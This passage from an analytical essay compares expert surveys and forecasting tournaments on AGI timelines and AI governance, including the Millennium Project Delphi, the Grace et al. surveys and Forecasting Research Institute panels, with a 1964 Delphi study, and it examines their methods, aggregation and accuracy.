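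The Millennium Project reported the share of respondents who rated each of the 41 requirements 9 or 10. The most popular, at 75%, was that an AGI must not be able to disable its own or another AGI's human-controlled off-switch, or prevent human intervention. The next two were that an AGI must identify itself as AI (74%) and that it must not let unauthorised people or machines operate or change it (73%). The least popular, at 28%, was to learn from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons when designing a UN agency for AGI.

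These percentages don't show how the remaining ratings were distributed, so they give less information about disagreement than the 1964 study's medians and quartile ranges. For example, 60% gave a 9 or 10 to making AGI respect the three laws of robotics devised by Isaac Asimov, one of the 1964 respondents, but the other 40% might have given it an 8 or a 1. One respondent objected that the laws are a plot device that Asimov himself kept showing to be inadequate. The published results include only the final ratings, so readers can't tell whether this objection changed anyone's mind.

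Between 179 and 190 people rated each of the five institutional models for effectiveness, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. These percentages come from the published counts:

| Proposed model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body representing governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency, with other international bodies handling some functions | 46% | 29% | 24% |
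| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips kept in a few centres under international supervision | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

No governance model had clear majority support, and the differences in ratings are too small to justify much of a ranking. Respondents disagreed most about the proposal to concentrate AI chips. A UN agency and an AGI that nobody owns received almost equal ratings, although they reflect quite different ideas about who should be in charge. Respondents rated each model separately and did not have to choose between them.

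The Millennium Project nevertheless reported that most of the panel agreed on governance that was both global and national. The organisers had partly assumed this in the questionnaire, where they asked several questions about what a UN agency should do before asking whether one would be effective. In the report's summary, they also recommended the three requirements that received the fewest 9s and 10s, including one to give AGI a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" (29%). Some of the other respondents may have given these proposals a 7 or 8, but the ratings had little effect on what the organisers recommended.

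At least one respondent used the ratings tactically, giving a 10 to monitoring for signs of superintelligence and explaining that a high score would make people more likely to discuss the idea. Gordon and Helmer had acknowledged the temptation to answer tactically in forecasts, and it is probably stronger when the questions are about policy.

### Who answered, and how the results were used

The Millennium Project recruited respondents through its national branches, called Nodes, and its other contacts. It wanted politicians, lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AI specialists. The participants included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder and someone from the Pamplona planetarium. Gordon and Glenn, two of the people running the study, were also on its panel. About 39% of participants came from Europe and 3% from Africa, and 76% of those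 who gave their gender were men.

People from 65 countries signed in, 338 in all, and 229 of them answered at least one question. (The report gives 113 as the number who answered nothing, but the other figures imply 109.) A panel like this can show what objections and suggestions a varied group of interested people came up with, but it can't be used to estimate what AI researchers in general think, let alone the public. Gordon warns in his handbook chapter that a Delphi panel's results do not predict the answers of a larger population or even of another Delphi panel.

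The study still led to policy work. According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, used the study as the basis for asking Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. Its members included Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In January 2026, Glenn was still pressing for international agreements in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (Glenn, 2026).

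The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) combines the expert interviews, the Delphi results and five scenarios for AGI up to 2035. Its publisher describes the Delphi as a survey of 335 people, although about a third of those who signed in answered none of the questions.

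## Surveys of AI experts compared with the 1964 study

Gordon helped run The Millennium Project's study of AGI. Other surveys of AI experts have looser ties to him, and many have no documented ties. Those most closely connected to him used the Delphi method or appeared in Technological Forecasting and Social Change, a journal he wrote for.

### Delphi studies and Gordon's journal

Within a decade of the 1964 study, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) ran a Delphi survey of AI experts, reported in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They divided the field into areas, imagined products that progress in each might lead to, and asked the panel when each product would exist as a prototype, when it would go on sale, and whether its uses were possible and desirable. Gordon and Helmer had admitted that it was a fault to request a single date for things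 that happen gradually, and asking for two dates partly fixed this. The panel was also better matched to the subject than the automation panel of 1964.

Firschein and colleagues used Delphi, a method from RAND, but hundreds of people were using it by 1973, so their choice doesn't show that they learned it from Gordon's work in particular. They also didn't start a tradition. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), a reaction published that October, mentions their Delphi study in a single line, and by 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library had recorded only one citation of the study, which is probably an undercount.

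In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, once and without feedback. The paper by Firschein and colleagues presents the results more readably than Michie had. Muehlhauser calculates from that version that 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. He knew of no later expert survey on the question until one in 2005.

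In 2011, Gordon's journal published another paper on the subject, "How Long Until Human-Level AI?" by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel. They questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence about milestones such as passing the Turing test and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Most expected human-level AI within decades, but respondents disagreed strongly about the timing and even the order of the milestones. The survey had only one round, so its documented link with Gordon is its publication in his journal.

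Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published two papers on AI forecasting there. "Forecasting Extreme Labor Displacement" (2020) reports another one-shot survey, this one of people at three AI conferences. Their median answer gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years. "Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" (2021) did use Delphi, but to decide which questions and methods forecasters should study, so it produced no dates for AI.

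In "Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse" (2025), Steve Barrett and colleagues used a Delphi study to estimate how much AI helps attackers at each stage of a cyberattack. They also used language models as simulated experts, and combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. This method looks much like Delphi joined to cross-impact analysis, but both techniques were so widespread by then that the similarity is weak evidence of Gordon's influence.

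### The one-shot surveys

The best-known AI surveys developed separately from the 1964 study. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed 549 people and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom list earlier polls of AI experts, including Michie's, one from a 2006 conference, and the survey by Baum and the Goertzels. Their question about dates closely follows one that Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had used, which asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI.

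Gordon and Helmer also asked experts for the dates by which an event would have a 50% and a 90% chance of happening, but the documented model for Müller and Bostrom's question is Sandberg and Bostrom's survey. In the 1964 study, the 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, it was about 2.3 times as far away, counting from 2013, the year they finished it, so their respondents left more room for a long delay.

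The largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), received responses in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the corresponding year was 2060. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers kept the questions nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which makes the editions easier to compare than the rounds of 1964. But they widened the survey from two publication venues to six, and most of the respondents were new.

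The 2047 date was calculated differently from the medians in the 1964 study. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analysts fit a curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If three people put the chance of an event by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%, so averaging gives a combined date of 2040. Gordon and Helmer would have used the middle person's 50% date, which must be later than 2040 because that person gives only a 40% chance by then.

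Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in a newer edition of the survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers still predicted that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than predicted, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

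Some recent surveys cover policy instead. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has brought back several features that one-shot surveys leave out. Between June and October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

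The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy and colleagues (2025) reported that experts gave, on average, a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

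In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Asking separately whether and when AGI will arrive avoids a 1964 problem, when some panelists answered "never" to a question about dates. The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the date by which experts thought AGI more likely than not falls in the late 2050s.

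The 2026 interval, from 2039 to 2065, describes the uncertainty of a typical expert, whereas Gordon and Helmer's quartile ranges measured how much their panel's members disagreed with one another. Experts could all give identical answers and still have an interval this wide. The 2026 interval nonetheless fits Gordon and Helmer's rule that the quartile range is about as wide as the time left until the median date.

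The main differences between these designs are as follows.

| | 1964 study | 2023 AI survey | 2022 tournament | Expert AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Organisers' invitations, half with RAND ties | Authors at six AI venues | Specialists and superforecasters | Specialists, superforecasters and public |
| Response | 82 of about 150 answered at least once | About 15% | 169 took part | 264 experts and superforecasters answered both waves 1 and 8 |
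| Wording | Often changed between rounds | Nearly the same as in 2016 and 2022 | Fixed | Fixed, with some questions repeated |
| Rounds and feedback | Four rounds with summaries | One round, no feedback | Several stages with discussion | Repeated surveys, not Delphi rounds |
| Exchange of reasons | Through the organisers | None | Directly, in teams | Written reasons, analysed and published afterwards |
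| Form of answer | 50% dates, some 90% dates | Three year–probability pairs | Probabilities and quantities | Probabilities, dates and quantities |
| Aggregation | Median and quartile range | Average of fitted curves | Group medians | Mostly group medians |
| Incentives | No prizes | Payment for taking part | Prizes for accuracy and persuasion | Varies by group |
| Later scoring | None planned | None built in | 38 questions by mid-2025 | As events settle the questions |

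### The same milestone, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked about full automation in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer was 2047. Others estimated when machines could do the work of every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined answer was 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions were also about feasibility, so laws or customers keeping people in work cannot explain the gap. The order of the questions may explain it. Before considering full automation, the second group considered particular occupations, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases.

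In 1964, nobody could separate the effect of rewording the machine-intelligence question from the effect of changes in the panel. Grace and colleagues assigned their two questions at random, which makes the effect of the questions much clearer, but they couldn't ask the respondents about it. In a Delphi, the organisers could have shown each group the other's date and asked for an explanation, to find out whether people saw a difference between the two milestones.

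*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the review of the field mentioned above, mixes up the definitions from two surveys. It reports the 69-year gap but defines the earlier milestone as machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person. That was Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is much easier to meet than the one Grace and colleagues used.

The Forecasting Research Institute also had a wording problem. It asked what percentage of its panelists would say at the end of 2030 that "rapid progress" best described events, and at first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These quantities differ because someone certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed this out under the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute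 corrected both the post and its report.

### Whether discussion brought people together

The 2022 tournament was a demanding test of whether exchanging reasons produces agreement. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and had a financial incentive to persuade one another. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that AI specialists and superforecasters were still far apart after months of debate. In the final forecasts, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%.

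The 1964 panels had moved much closer together, perhaps partly because the organisers dropped some of the most divisive questions. The subject probably matters too, since a panelist with no firm opinion about when reliable weather forecasts would arrive could easily move towards the median, whereas many people in the tournament had thought about AI risk for years and had already heard the other side's best arguments. If so, Delphi's convergence depends on people not being very attached to their first answers, and the tournament was not mainly a failure of discussion.

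Later events haven't settled the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall, so neither group can cite a better record as a reason for the other to change its view.

The institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, how important a technology AI would be by 2040. Experts who answered both times raised their average rating only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. Because the same people answered the same question, this comparison avoids the changes of wording and membership that undermine many comparisons in the 1964 study. But any change may be a response to nine months of news rather than to other people's opinions.

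### Conditional questions

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely an AI catastrophe would be if progress by 2030 was slow, and how likely if it was rapid. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 for slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% for rapid progress. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimate is more than twelve times as high.

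Each of these is a judgement about how one development changes the probability of another, like an entry in Gordon's matrix. His consistency check also applies to them. The experts' overall probability of an AI catastrophe was 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the 2050 figures would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress and the 2100 figures about 38%, even though both refer to rapid progress by 2030. The possibility of intermediate progress could explain the mismatch, and a panel's medians can fail the check even when every member's answers pass it.

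There is little reason to think the institute got the idea from Gordon. Neither its report on this wave nor the one on AGI mentions cross-impact analysis, and its methods come from forecasting tournaments, where conditional questions are a natural extension of ordinary ones. The institute also does much less with the answers than cross-impact analysts, who judge every pair of events in both directions and then simulate the chain of effects. It asks about one condition and a few outcomes, without simulating further effects. It took the same approach to benefits in its next survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts in that survey linked rapid progress to a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

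A known flaw of conditional questions is that a forecast of what would follow an event doesn't show what the event would cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates this with elections. The economy might do badly after a Democratic victory because a bad economy helped the Democrats to win. Similarly, fierce competition between companies might both speed up AI and make it more dangerous, so the panel's figures don't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Gordon's plastics example has a version of the same problem.

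Alexander thinks AI forecasters might get around the problem by estimating all 1,024 combinations of ten variables, which no human panel would agree to do. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses AI models as a panel. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median of four models put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, three times the human experts' figure. The models also estimate how the risk would change if AI capabilities grew faster than expected. But Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Nobody has yet shown that this gap has closed.

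### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

Knowing how to build AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting it. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Sackman had made much the same complaint about Delphi panels in 1974. The 95 predictions were mostly individual statements rather than survey answers, however. In a similar collection, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or a single series of interviews, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary AI researchers believed.

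The best argument for surveying AI experts is that superforecasters, the obvious alternative, have done worse. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, which was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

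Todd is a member of the panel and has an interest in the result. These misses are also not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue. Eighteen months of fast progress can therefore show that AI experts were right about the pace in that period, but not that they are better forecasters in general.

The choice of AI researchers to survey also matters. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. A survey that samples from conference papers could miss much of this difference if companies publish less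 of their work. In Todd's comparison, company leaders made the most accurate forecasts and were only slightly too optimistic.

The 1964 panel's forecast for the IQ-test machine was about three decades too early, and the December 2024 researchers' forecast for mathematics was too late by almost as much. Because forecasts have been wrong in both directions, nobody can correct the next survey by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.
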